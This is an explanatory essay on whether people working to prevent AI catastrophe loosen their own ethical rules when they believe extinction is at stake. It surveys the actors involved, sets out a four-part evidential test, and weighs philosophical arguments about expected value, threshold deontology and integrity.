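# Do people who work to prevent AI catastrophe relax their own ethical rules when the stakes are existential?

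## What would count as relaxing one's rules, and whose conduct is in question?

AI safety is a field of research, advocacy and engineering that aims to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Many people in the field worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Roughly, they fear that companies will build systems more capable than any human before anyone knows how to make such systems pursue the goals people intend.

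Believing that everyone might die could plausibly loosen a person's scruples, because a slanted statistic or a broken promise seems minor by comparison. People close to the field have worried about this too. Effective altruism is the charitable movement that pays for much AI safety work. *Effective Altruism and Utilitarianism*, an essay on its discussion forum, argues that the movement gives some members "ready-made rationalisations" for dishonesty or theft, because they can see themselves as working towards overwhelmingly important ends.

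Whether the belief has had this effect is an empirical question, and people who argue about it tend to conflate three claims: that somebody broke a rule, that the stakes were the reason, and that the breach was wrong. A leaked memo may prove that a company broke a promise without showing why. And a person may lie out of sincere concern for humanity and still be wrong to do so, although some philosophers would argue that such a lie can be right.

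### Who speaks of extinction

The common reference point is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

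The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. In a preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted, they wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that they hoped a succinct statement would open up discussion. It is so short that signing it commits a person to very little, and not to any probability, date or policy. The signatures show that the heads of three companies were willing to speak of extinction in public, but not how much the thought influences their daily work.

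A safety-motivated actor is a person or organisation that gives the prevention of AI catastrophe as a main reason for what it does. The term covers groups that agree on little else. One of the oldest research groups among them is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded in 2000 to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that aligning such a system with human values would be a separate problem, and the institute changed course. MIRI now holds that "the default outcome is human extinction" and that the world should stop AI development altogether until someone solves the alignment problem.

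Campaigners want to bring about that stop through public pressure. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. PauseAI's *FAQ* lists human extinction among the risks the group wants to reduce, and describes its method as lobbying and peaceful protest for a pause on the largest general-purpose systems. Stop AI, which two former PauseAI activists started in 2024, wants a permanent ban. It calls itself a non-violent civil resistance organisation, and its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. According to the same guide, ControlAI prefers to lobby legislators and has persuaded British MPs and Lords to sign a statement on extinction risk.

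Much of the field's money comes from donors influenced by effective altruism, a research field and practical movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping that do the most good. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, describes people who fund malaria nets and campaign against factory farms, and who took up AI because they judged it an enormous and neglected problem that affects both present and future generations. The main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. Most of its AI money comes from Good Ventures, which its staff describe in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked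 on grantmakers* as their primary funding partner. A research group with one dominant funder has an everyday reason to keep quiet about that funder's faults, regardless of what the group believes about extinction.

The last group, which has the most power, consists of companies whose founders named safety as an aim. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Altman had already called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a 2015 blog post, which Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes. Safe Superintelligence, whose co-founder Ilya Sutskever signed the 2023 statement while at OpenAI, says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Anthropic's founders wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that a race between companies or nations could lead to the release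 of untrustworthy systems, with results that "could be catastrophic". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), four of Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei, signed the stronger 2023 statement about extinction two months later.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in a post that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, adding, "This is not a marketing stunt" (Novara Media, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*). Two current employees publicly backed him, according to Fortune (2026). One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. In the same week Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who had long expected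 a fairly gradual and manageable transition, warned that "most people could die", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). These statements are good evidence of what safety researchers sincerely believe, but weaker evidence about the executives who sign contracts and set release dates, and they cannot settle what drove any particular decision.

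### The vocabulary of rules

A small domestic example introduces most of the terms. A woman waters her neighbour's plants while he is abroad, and his car keys hang by the door. She also volunteers at a food bank whose van has broken down, and forty families are waiting for a delivery.

A side constraint is a rule, such as not lying or stealing, that limits what one may do even for a good end. If she accepts a side constraint against taking other people's property, she leaves the keys on the hook. Consequentialism is the view that only the outcomes of acts make them right or wrong. Its best-known form is utilitarianism, which measures outcomes by well-being, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers disagree about which theories count as consequentialist. Naive consequentialism means deciding case by case on one's own estimate of outcomes, and breaking ordinary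 rules whenever the estimate favours it. If she reasons this way, she predicts that the neighbour will never notice and the families will eat, so she drives off.

Many consequentialists would tell her not to. The EA Forum's *Naive vs. sophisticated consequentialism* contrasts the naive version with one in which a person adopts whichever motives will lead to the best results. Its example is rule-breaking, which tends to lower trust in society and in the rule-breaker's own group. If people heard what she had done, they would stop lending things to the food bank. The philosopher Richard Chappell (2022), in *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism*, thinks that acting on crude first-pass calculations "would be predictably disastrous". So being a consequentialist is not, by itself, evidence that a person relaxes their ethical rules. This matters because many people equate effective altruism with utilitarianism,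 as the encyclopedia entry *Effective Altruism* observes, and then infer from the label how effective altruists behave.

Threshold deontology is the view that side constraints hold until the harm to be prevented passes some very high level. Someone who holds this view would not take another person's car without permission for a food delivery, but would take it to help a child who has stopped breathing. Extinction would pass almost any threshold, which is why the view attracts attention in AI safety.

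A precommitment is a promise to act in a set way later, and it is supposed to hold even when one would rather do otherwise. In its charter, OpenAI undertook to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work) before it did. The charter suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a trigger. Anthropic announced in 2023 that it planned public commitments to develop models beyond a certain capability only if they met safety standards. These became its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Anthropic also has a strategy it calls a race to the top, which is to stay at the frontier so that its safety practices put pressure on rivals.

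Each case has two rival explanations, norm relaxation and pretext. Norm relaxation means departing from an ethical rule that one had earlier stated or followed, and citing the stakes as the reason. Pretext means citing the stakes for conduct that was really motivated by money, power or rivalry. The two can look identical from outside, because in both someone breaks a rule and cites the stakes.

### A four-part test

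To show that belief in extreme stakes loosened somebody's rules, the evidence has to support four things:

1. The actor had stated the rule, or had visibly followed it, before the episode.
2. The actor departed from it.
3. The actor gave the stakes as the reason at the time.
4. Comparable actors who lack the belief behave better.

Conduct counts as relaxing a rule only if the person or organization already held that rule, though conduct that doesn't meet this test may still be bad. Written rules are fairly easy to find in this field. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *What is effective altruism?* contains a promise to "strive to be honest and trustworthy", with a list of backers that includes the Future of Life Institute, Nate Soares of MIRI and Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy. *Effective altruism in depth* rejects "ends justify the means" reasoning outright. PauseAI lists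 honesty on its values page and promises not to sugarcoat its message. Conduct should be judged by the rules in force at the time. OpenAI issued new principles in April 2026 that dwell more on prosperity and the distribution of power than its charter did, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* describes, so the charter is the right standard for what the company did in 2023 but a doubtful one for what it does now.

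Conduct that looks bad is not a breach unless it departs from the rule. Many promises in this field contain exceptions or hedged wording ("strive", "plan", "typical"), so an accusation can turn out to be wrong once someone reads the exact text. It is fair to criticize a promise so loose that no conduct could break it, but that is a different criticism from saying that someone broke it.

The timing of the explanation is an imperfect way to tell sincere rule-breakers from opportunists. If someone cites the stakes only afterwards, in a press statement or a courtroom, the explanation is probably a pretext. Emails and minutes from the week of the decision are much better evidence, but they can also mislead. A chief executive can invoke humanity in an internal memo because it motivates staff, and somebody who lies for the cause has good reason not to write that down. PauseAI argues against the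 cruder charge that companies invented the extinction story to sell products. It says that Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others were giving the warning long before they could have had any AI to sell, and that firms normally play down the dangers of what they make. This history shows that the belief is real and older than the companies' interest in it, but somebody can still use a real belief as cover for a decision made for money.

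If organisations that give no thought to extinction break the same sort of rule just as often, ordinary incentives are enough to explain the breach. The belief that extinction is at stake may have played some part, but the evidence can be explained without it.

Suitable comparisons are scarce. Meta is an obvious candidate, since its leaders did not sign the 2023 statement. So is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose leadership does not discuss extreme risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025). But Meta makes its money from advertising, and DeepSeek answers to a different government. People who fear a catastrophe also make more promises about it, such as a promise to pause, and so have more promises to break. It is fairer to compare conduct that any firm could get wrong, such as candour with regulators, or to ask what share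 of its own promises each firm kept.

Changes across the AI industry give some reason to take ordinary incentives seriously as an explanation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes companies that once broadly prohibited military work and now seek it. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, pointed to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among others. Competition would explain the change, but all three companies have leaders who signed the extinction statement, so belief in existential stakes could explain it too. A drug or car maker that dropped a safety pledge might be a better control.

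To illustrate the test, suppose a small research charity has a published rule that it prints every outside reviewer's comments with its reports. It is about to send a legislature its estimate of the risk from AI, and one reviewer thinks the figure is ten times too high. The director leaves that review out and writes to a colleague the same afternoon: "We can't let one sceptic sink this bill when everyone's life is riding on it." The director has broken the charity's rule and given the stakes as the reason. The next step is to compare the charity with think tanks that have the same rule and lobby the same legislature on pensions or farm subsidies. The director's belief looks like the cause if nearly all of them print their hostile reviews, but if half of them quietly omit such reviews before a vote, lobbying is enough to explain what the director did.

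The case would be one of pretext if the email had instead said that the charity's largest donor could not stand the reviewer, and humanity's survival had come up only after a journalist called. The test does not settle, in any of these versions, whether the director did wrong. That depends on whether high enough stakes can ever justify concealment, which is a question for moral argument.

### Why scandals mislead

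The cases available for testing are a biased sample because scandals lead to lawsuits, leaks and long articles, while someone who is tempted by the stakes to break a rule but keeps it gives reporters nothing to use. Everyone in the field has heard of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder gave to AI safety causes before a jury convicted him of fraud, but nobody keeps a list of the donations that charities returned.

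Even published examples of restraint tend to appear after a scandal. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, says that she expelled the two future founders of Stop AI because they wanted to break the law. "I kicked them out", she told Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, an article that appeared only because a man had allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's house. Months earlier, the suspect had asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and Stop AI says that he got a firm yes. The exchange became news when he was in custody. After a security scare at OpenAI, Transformer published a guide to the protest groups. It reported that Stop AI had warned the authorities about one of its own senior members, and that the Center for AI Safety had parted with a newly hired podcaster after it emerged that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction". These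 accounts come largely from organisations with an interest in looking restrained. Still, it is hard to believe that the movement's only expulsions and refusals were those that came up in coverage of a crime.

The distortion can be large. Suppose 200 people face a real temptation to break a rule for the cause, and 10 give in. Journalists uncover 8 of the 10 breaches and hear about 4 of the 190 refusals. Two-thirds of the 12 cases on the public record are then breaches, although only 5 per cent of the people tempted gave in.

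The record is also biased the other way, because it omits lies that are never discovered, and people who think the world depends on a secret may keep it well. Nobody knows how large either bias is, so a tally of scandals cannot give the rate at which believers break their rules. Comparing believers with non-believers helps somewhat, since the press misses quiet restraint at Meta just as it does at MIRI. But this works only if reporters look equally hard at both, and a safety organisation caught cheating makes a better story.

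## Does a large enough stake justify breaking moral rules?

The charity director who omits a hostile review to save an AI bill could defend the omission with a calculation. Suppose an act causes the loss of C lives, or equally bad harm, and lowers the chance of human extinction by p. If extinction would mean the loss of N lives, the act saves pN lives on average. Someone who judges acts only by their expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, should go ahead whenever pN is greater than C.

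About 8 billion people are alive today, so lowering the risk of human extinction by even one in a million would save an expected 8,000 lives (0.000001 × 8 billion). By this reasoning, an omission that lowered the risk by that much would be right unless it did as much harm as killing 8,000 people, and a misleading report to a legislature does far less harm than that.

Counting future people leads to stranger results. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term "existential risk", estimated in a 2013 paper that the expected loss from an existential catastrophe is greater than 10¹⁶ lives, or ten million billion. He called this conservative because it leaves out space colonisation and minds that run on computers. Lowering the risk by one in a million is then worth 10 billion lives, which is more than the number of people now alive. Taken literally, this reasoning would make it right to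 sacrifice billions of living people for that one-in-a-million reduction.

Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes Bostrom's estimate and argues that figures like it are inflated. He starts with cumulative risk. In a toy model, humanity faces a 10 per cent risk of extinction every century, and 10 billion people live in each. Surviving this century then gains nine more centuries on average, or 90 billion lives, so the one-in-a-million improvement is worth 90,000 lives instead of 10 billion. At 10 billion lives per century, humanity would have to last about 100 million years to reach 10¹⁶ lives, and the risk would have to fall to roughly one in a million per century and stay there.

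The argument still works with a smaller N, though its conclusion is less extreme. Eight thousand present lives outweigh almost any lie, so an AI safety advocate who is confident enough that a lie would slightly lower the risk can justify it without taking any view about the distant future.

### Thresholds and emergencies

Few people decide everything by expected value, so the calculation matters more if people who accept side constraints also find it persuasive. Threshold deontologists are the obvious candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* considers six ways believers in strict rules might respond to a catastrophe and finds only two very plausible. One is Kant's absolutism, which holds that people must do what is right even if the world perishes. The other is to set a threshold of harm above which a rule no longer binds. In the encyclopedia's example,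 a hidden nuclear device will kill many people unless someone tortures an innocent person. If the threshold is between two lives and a thousand, torture is forbidden to save two people but permitted to save a thousand.

Some philosophers set a single threshold for how bad a catastrophe must be to justify breaking any moral rule, while others use a sliding scale on which a graver wrong needs a worse catastrophe to excuse it. The sliding scale makes rule-breaking easier to justify in AI safety, where most of the alleged breaches are lies, broken promises and secrecy. A misleading footnote, for example, should take much less to justify than torture.

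Nobody has a good account of where the threshold lies, or why it should be a thousand lives rather than nine hundred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a perverse result. If the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, it might be permissible to endanger one more person, because killing an innocent to save them all would then be allowed.

A threshold is also harder to apply to AI because it could count expected lives saved or only lives that the breach would probably save. A lie with a one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion people saves 8,000 lives in expectation, which passes a threshold of a thousand, even though the lie will almost certainly prevent nothing. Counting expected lives would therefore permit almost any deception that helps AI safety slightly. The stricter reading requires that the catastrophe be likely without the breach and that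 the breach be likely to stop it, and hardly anything an advocate does would meet both conditions. The torture example persuades people because the torture is sure to work, so the stricter reading seems closer to what they accept.

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer described the best-known exception of this kind, which he called "supreme emergency". His example was Britain in 1940, when defeat by Nazi Germany looked close and Britain bombed German cities, deliberately killing civilians. Walzer hesitantly accepted this, but only if the danger was both imminent and far more horrifying than the usual dangers of war. Even then, he thought, the rule against killing civilians still applies, and leaders who override it are guilty of a wrong. *Even Dirtier Hands in War* lists his conditions more fully: the state is the victim of aggression, it is about to lose, and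 defeat would bring extreme and widespread violations of human rights.

Extinction is more horrifying than any defeat, but the other conditions fit AI badly. People who share Jacob Coxon's fear that everyone could be dead by the end of the decade may call the danger imminent, but many experts would disagree. In 1940, the existence of the German army was not in dispute. AI companies are also not attacking anyone. Above all, Britain had few other ways to strike back, whereas people who fear AI can still lobby, publish and protest.

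In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* (2020), Jeremy Waldron considers whether an enemy could claim the same permission to break moral rules. In AI, people with opposite aims could both claim it. If a campaigner may lie to slow development down, an executive who sincerely believes that a dictatorship will otherwise build superintelligence first may lie to speed it up. Both think that everything is at stake, but at least one of them is wrong about whether development should slow down or speed up.

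### How far Greaves and MacAskill go

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two Oxford philosophers, are often cited for the idea that very high stakes outweigh moral constraints. Their actual argument is narrower. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, first argue that the best options available today are those that do most for the far future. They then try to show that people ought to choose such options even if consequentialism is false:

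1. When the stakes are very high, no serious side constraints are involved and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. The most important decisions people face today meet those conditions.
3. So in those decisions one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

They have in mind decisions such as where to donate and which career to take, and choosing between charities doesn't require lying or stealing. In a footnote, they ask whether strong longtermism would justify the guillotine if the French Revolution had good long-term effects. They answer no, because constraints against such serious wrongs are plausibly absolute or nearly so, and because there is almost always another way to get a similar long-term benefit. For example, France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

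In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen attributes to them, and rejects, the broader principle that constraints tend to become insignificant when the stakes are high. *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, by contrast, calls the 2021 principle extremely modest and points out that moderate deontologists already let the stakes override even the most serious constraints.

Greaves and MacAskill rule out atrocities, but their position on lies and broken promises is less clear. They write that comparatively minor constraints give way when a huge amount is at stake, and they treat Kant's refusal to lie even to save a friend's life as a standard example of taking rules too far. They do not say whether a misleading safety report counts as a minor breach or a serious one. Most of the conduct that critics allege in AI safety raises the same question.

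Some philosophers reject the argument at an earlier step. Non-aggregationists deny that tiny benefits to each of an enormous number of people can add up to a duty. Others doubt that benefits to future people can outweigh constraints when an act also changes who will exist, since nobody is then better off than they would otherwise have been. Greaves and MacAskill reply that these objections would also rule out plausible duties. One Briton's decision to fight in the Second World War made almost no difference to any other particular person, yet it may have been a duty. Governments ought to have a climate policy even though it changes who will be born. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their examples do not involve giving up a chance to save many identified people, which is a real weakness. But the second objection does not apply to the extinction of people now alive, because they already exist.

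### Two warnings

Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent several months at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks this style of reasoning is dangerous. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres cites the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström's worry that political leaders might excuse atrocities if they believed a minute reduction in existential risk was worth billions of living people. Torres adds that people who believe the stakes are that high may use extraordinary means against anyone who stands in their way.

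The calculation with 10¹⁶ lives shows that the worry is based on a fair reading of the arithmetic. Torres has less evidence about how people behave. The article mostly describes pressure on critics, such as collaborators who withdrew after others pressured them, and a phone call telling a member not to criticise an affiliated charity. Torres also acknowledges that some longtermists have proposed limits on what people may do for the sake of the far future.

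Peter Singer, a utilitarian whose work helped inspire effective altruism, gave a similar warning. In *The Hinge of History*, Singer (2021) wrote that treating extinction as the overriding concern can shrink every other problem to almost nothing and provide a rationale for doing almost anything to survive. He pointed to Marx, whose vision of communism as the goal of history gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes, though Marx never contemplated a regime that terrorised people in his name. Singer did not accuse anyone now working to prevent extinction of planning atrocities. He advised them to prefer ways of reducing the risk that also help present people, such as education and relief from poverty.

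Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the same argument would count against Singer's own early work. Someone could have warned him that his figures on the suffering of billions of farm animals might one day justify terrible acts, and he would hardly have dropped the subject. Another reader distinguished the claim that a view is false from the claim that it is dangerous to publicise. Both replies are fair up to a point. The history Singer cites cannot show that extinction matters less than people think, but it does give a reason to expect that some followers will take a doctrine further than its founders intended, and a doctrine with no upper limit on its stakes gives them little reason to stop.

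### The reply from within consequentialism

Many of the people who take extinction most seriously accept the expected-value reasoning but still conclude that people should keep moral rules. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) gave the best-known version of this argument in AI safety in *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He thinks evolution shaped people to seek power while sincerely believing that they act for the group. Revolutionaries start out feeling morally superior to a corrupt regime and become corrupt themselves without planning to. A person's belief that seizing power would be good for everyone is therefore poor evidence that it would be.

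Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware". He proposes a rule that sounds paradoxical: for the good of the tribe, do not cheat to seize power even when doing so would benefit the tribe. The rule has to cover real benefits as well as apparent ones, because otherwise any would-be ruler could claim that in his case the benefit was real.

He applies the idea to a thought experiment in which pushing one innocent person in front of a train is certain to save five others. He suggests that a human being could answer that people with corrupted hardware can never be certain of this. He then calls this answer a dodge, because circumstances can force such choices on people. He does not think that rules are right in themselves, and he would accept that a well-designed AI with no tendency to be corrupted by power might push the man. His argument is consequentialist and depends on the human tendency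 to be corrupted by power.

Yudkowsky's argument also applies to fewer cases than its admirers sometimes suppose. He describes a bias towards acts that benefit the person who does them, so the argument applies strongly to a founder who concludes that humanity needs him to control the company. It applies less to a junior researcher who leaks a document and loses her job, because all she gains is a clear conscience.

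The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare had worked out a more general version in *Moral Thinking* (1981), which distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple learned rules and feel guilty if they break them. At the critical level, with time and good information, they work out which rules have the best results if people live by them. An imaginary "archangel" with perfect knowledge and no bias could think critically all the time. Hare thought human beings should mostly follow their intuitions, because under pressure they lack information and tend to reason in their own favour. But he also allowed critical thinking when rules conflict or a case is very unusual. Someone who believes that the world may end within ten years will naturally think their case is unusual.

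Christiano (2016), in *Integrity for consequentialists*, offered a test for individual decisions. The person deciding compares consequences as any consequentialist would, but pretends that choosing an act causes everyone to know that he is the kind of person who chooses it. If he is tempted to break a promise, he weighs the bad effects of the other person having known all along that he would break it in these circumstances.

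The charity director easily fails this test. If legislators had known that the charity leaves out hostile reviews whenever a bill is in danger, they would not have relied on its figures, and the omission would have achieved nothing. Christiano also argues that the expected damage to trust stays about the same when the person is less likely to be caught. If the chance of discovery falls from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, other people see a tenth as many betrayals, but they learn about ten times as much from each one about how people behave when they think nobody is looking.

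Christiano's commitment to integrity still allows exceptions. He writes that he would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would give away a secret, and that he gives promises a lot of weight but does not consider them inviolable.

Besides being biased or dishonest, people may be wrong about what to maximise, a danger Karnofsky (2022) raised in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. Someone who pursues one goal as far as possible will sacrifice everything it leaves out, including things that later turn out to matter. Karnofsky thought that effective altruists mostly resisted this temptation, but he credited their good judgement and moderation, and thought the movement's ideas gave them too little guidance. He published the essay in September 2022, two months before FTX collapsed, and later said he would write its reassuring parts differently.

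Even a group of unbiased people with the right goal can go wrong if each member is free to act alone, because one member's mistake is enough to cause harm. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. For example, 50 researchers might each be able to leak a confidential document about a dangerous technique. Leaking it would do more harm than good, but each researcher, judging independently, has a 2 per cent chance of thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. With 200 researchers, it is about 98 per cent.

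A researcher can avoid the unilateralist's curse by asking what most of the others would do and doing the same, or by keeping a rule against acting alone. The calculation assumes that the 200 researchers make independent errors. If they all read the same forum and share the same mistake, consulting one another will not help. The problem reverses when any one person can block an action, because the most fearful person then decides.

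Scott Alexander uses similar reasoning to defend firm rules in *What Deontological Bars?*, with the assassination of elected leaders as his example. Bad policies can kill thousands of people, but some gun owner always thinks a given leader's policies are terrible, so without a rule against assassination every leader would face constant attempts. A few people may be able to foresee that a killing would turn out well, but far more only think they can, and someone who feels sure can't easily tell which group they belong to.

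### Putting numbers on the reply

Whether this reply works depends on how often people are wrong and how much damage they do when they are. As an invented example, suppose people are tempted to break a rule to prevent extinction on 100,000 occasions, and breaking it is justified on 100 of them (0.1 per cent). Suppose also that they recognise 90 per cent of those 100 cases, and wrongly see a justification in 2 per cent of the other 99,900.

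They will then feel justified in breaking a rule on 2,088 occasions, and they will be right on 90 of them, or about 4 per cent. They judge correctly in 98 per cent of the cases where they ought to hold back, but warranted breaches are so rare that the 1,998 mistakes still far outnumber them.

Suppose that a rightful breach lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million and a wrongful one raises it by the same amount. A wrongful lie could raise the risk by discrediting honest warnings, for instance, or by making rivals less willing to agree to a pause. There are about 22 wrongful breaches for each rightful one, so a policy of breaching whenever it feels justified raises the risk overall. A larger N makes this policy worse, because more lives depend on the same mistakes.

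The result changes if wrongful breaches do little damage. The table shows the average number of lives gained or lost each time somebody breaks a rule because they feel justified, before subtracting the direct harm C.

| Harm of a wrongful breach, relative to the good of a rightful one | 8 billion lives at stake | 10¹⁶ lives at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | −7,300 | −9.1 billion |
| One tenth | −420 | −530 million |
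| One fiftieth | +190 | +240 million |

The break-even point is about 1/22. Below that, the case for breaking rules is as strong as before. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake and a ratio of 1/50, a policy of breaking rules would be worth it even if every breach cost 200 million lives. The consequentialist reply therefore depends on an estimate of how much wrongful breaches increase the risk, which nobody has measured, and it sets no fixed limit on what people may do.

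The ratio seems likely to be well above 1/22 for some kinds of breach. For example, a public figure caught lying about AI risk can discredit many other people's warnings. The ratio could easily be lower for other kinds. If a campaigner tells one small lie in a private meeting, and the lie proves unnecessary, it probably has no effect on the risk of extinction. The person she lied to still has a complaint, but that complaint counts toward C, which a large N outweighs.

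Better judgement would also change the result. If the harms are equal, acting on a feeling that breaking a rule is justified would do more good than harm only if people had that feeling in fewer than about one in 1,100 of the cases where it isn't justified. Some people may be that careful, but Alexander's point about forecasters applies to them too, because plenty of careless people would describe themselves that way.

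### What happens as the numbers grow

So far the error rate has stayed fixed as N grew, but in practice it would probably rise. To justify harm equal to one death, an act must lower the risk of extinction by at least one in 8 billion if only present people count, but by only one in 10¹⁶ on Bostrom's estimate. No one can tell whether a particular lie lowers the risk by one in 10¹⁶ or raises it by ten times as much. But anyone can imagine a way the lie might lower the risk by that much, so people can make almost any act look justified.

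If false alarms rose from 2 per cent to 10 per cent of unwarranted cases, a felt justification would be right less than 1 per cent of the time, and the break-even ratio would fall from 1/22 to 1/111. This gives defenders of rules some support, because the bigger the claimed stakes, the less a person should trust the feeling that they justify a breach. But that support is limited, because error rates cannot exceed 100 per cent, while the number of future people, N, has no upper bound. Adding more future people can therefore make any case with a positive expected value overwhelming.

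Some philosophers conclude that expected value fails at such extremes. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives on average, but whoever takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die without saving anyone. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it requires such gambles.

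Avoiding fanaticism, in which tiny chances of enormous payoffs decide what to do, also has an unwelcome consequence. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a long series of gambles, each offering a slightly lower chance of a much larger prize than the one before. Anyone who prefers the first gamble to the last, and ranks the options consistently, must at some step refuse an enormous increase in the prize because of a tiny drop in probability. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively accept the gambles, though they regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

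They think tiny probabilities are less of a problem for society than for individuals. A billion dollars of careful spending might have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. People sensibly act on smaller chances, such as when they wear a cycle helmet. A $10,000 donation with a proportional effect has a one-in-10-billion chance. Most individual lies and broken promises are closer to the donation. A chief executive or head of government may sometimes make a decision closer to the billion dollars, and the tiny-probability argument then gives them less reason not to break moral rules.

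### Would more rules help?

Even if case-by-case calculation is unreliable, telling people to be more deontological may be the wrong response. Everyday rules work well because everyday situations repeat, so people know in advance what lying to a friend or stealing from a shop looks like. Someone who runs an AI company or a large foundation faces choices that few people have faced before, so the right rule is much harder to write beforehand.

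People can also follow the wording of a rule while doing what it was meant to prevent. The charity director, who has promised to print every outside reviewer's comments, could decide that the sceptic was really an "informal adviser" and drop the review with a clear conscience. To stop her, the rule would have to define "reviewer", and the charity would probably think of adding a definition only after she had dropped the review. Someone who sincerely intends to obey a constraint may therefore break it as readily as a sincere utilitarian miscalculates.

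People in AI safety disagree about what their moral rules forbid. Alexander took up the subject because some people want to help the least irresponsible companies win the race to superintelligence, others want to pause or ban the research, and each side is nervous about the other. In reply, *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs* argues that such rules should depend on what the person acting believes. Suppose two engineers do the same job at the same company, but one thinks the work has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone and the other thinks the danger is negligible. A rule against knowingly endangering the public would forbid the work only for the first engineer. The rule would still count against her if she said she was building AI to make it safe, so moral rules can constrain the people building AI as well as their critics.

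Asking who has the authority to decide may be more useful than adding rules. Voters give a health minister the job of choosing between patients when money is short, but nobody gave the charity director the job of deciding what legislators may know. If she could ask the legislators, they would surely want the missing review, which suggests that she is overriding their judgement while claiming to serve their interests. This test still allows someone to break a rule in a true emergency, when there is no time to ask and nearly everyone would agree afterwards. But an action based on a belief that most of the public does not share cannot easily pass the test, however well founded the belief is.

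Defenders of strict rules also face an unsolved problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the paradox of deontology. If breaking a rule is bad, more breaches ought to be worse than fewer, so it is unclear why someone shouldn't break one promise to stop others from breaking a hundred. Some deontologists answer that wrongs to different people cannot be added together. But if wrongs cannot be added, it is hard to see why harms can, and if harms cannot be added, five deaths are no worse than one. Few deontologists accept that conclusion, and even fewer would accept that 8 billion deaths are no worse than one.

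### Trusting someone who might lie about it

Even if a consequentialist accepts all the arguments for keeping moral rules and says so in public, listeners have reason for doubt, because someone willing to lie for the greater good would say the same thing. An advocate of naive consequentialism who understood how much people dislike it would have good reason to denounce it. Hoffman, in *Taking integrity literally*, observes that simple consequentialist reasoning often seems to imply that one should trick others for the greater good, and falsely claiming to be honest is a very useful way to do that.

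A statement that honest and dishonest people are equally likely to make is no evidence of honesty. Keeping a difficult promise is better evidence. Suppose a funder is 80 per cent confident that a research group is sincere, and that sincere groups keep a difficult promise 95 per cent of the time and insincere ones 30 per cent of the time. If the group keeps its promise, the funder's confidence should rise to about 93 per cent.

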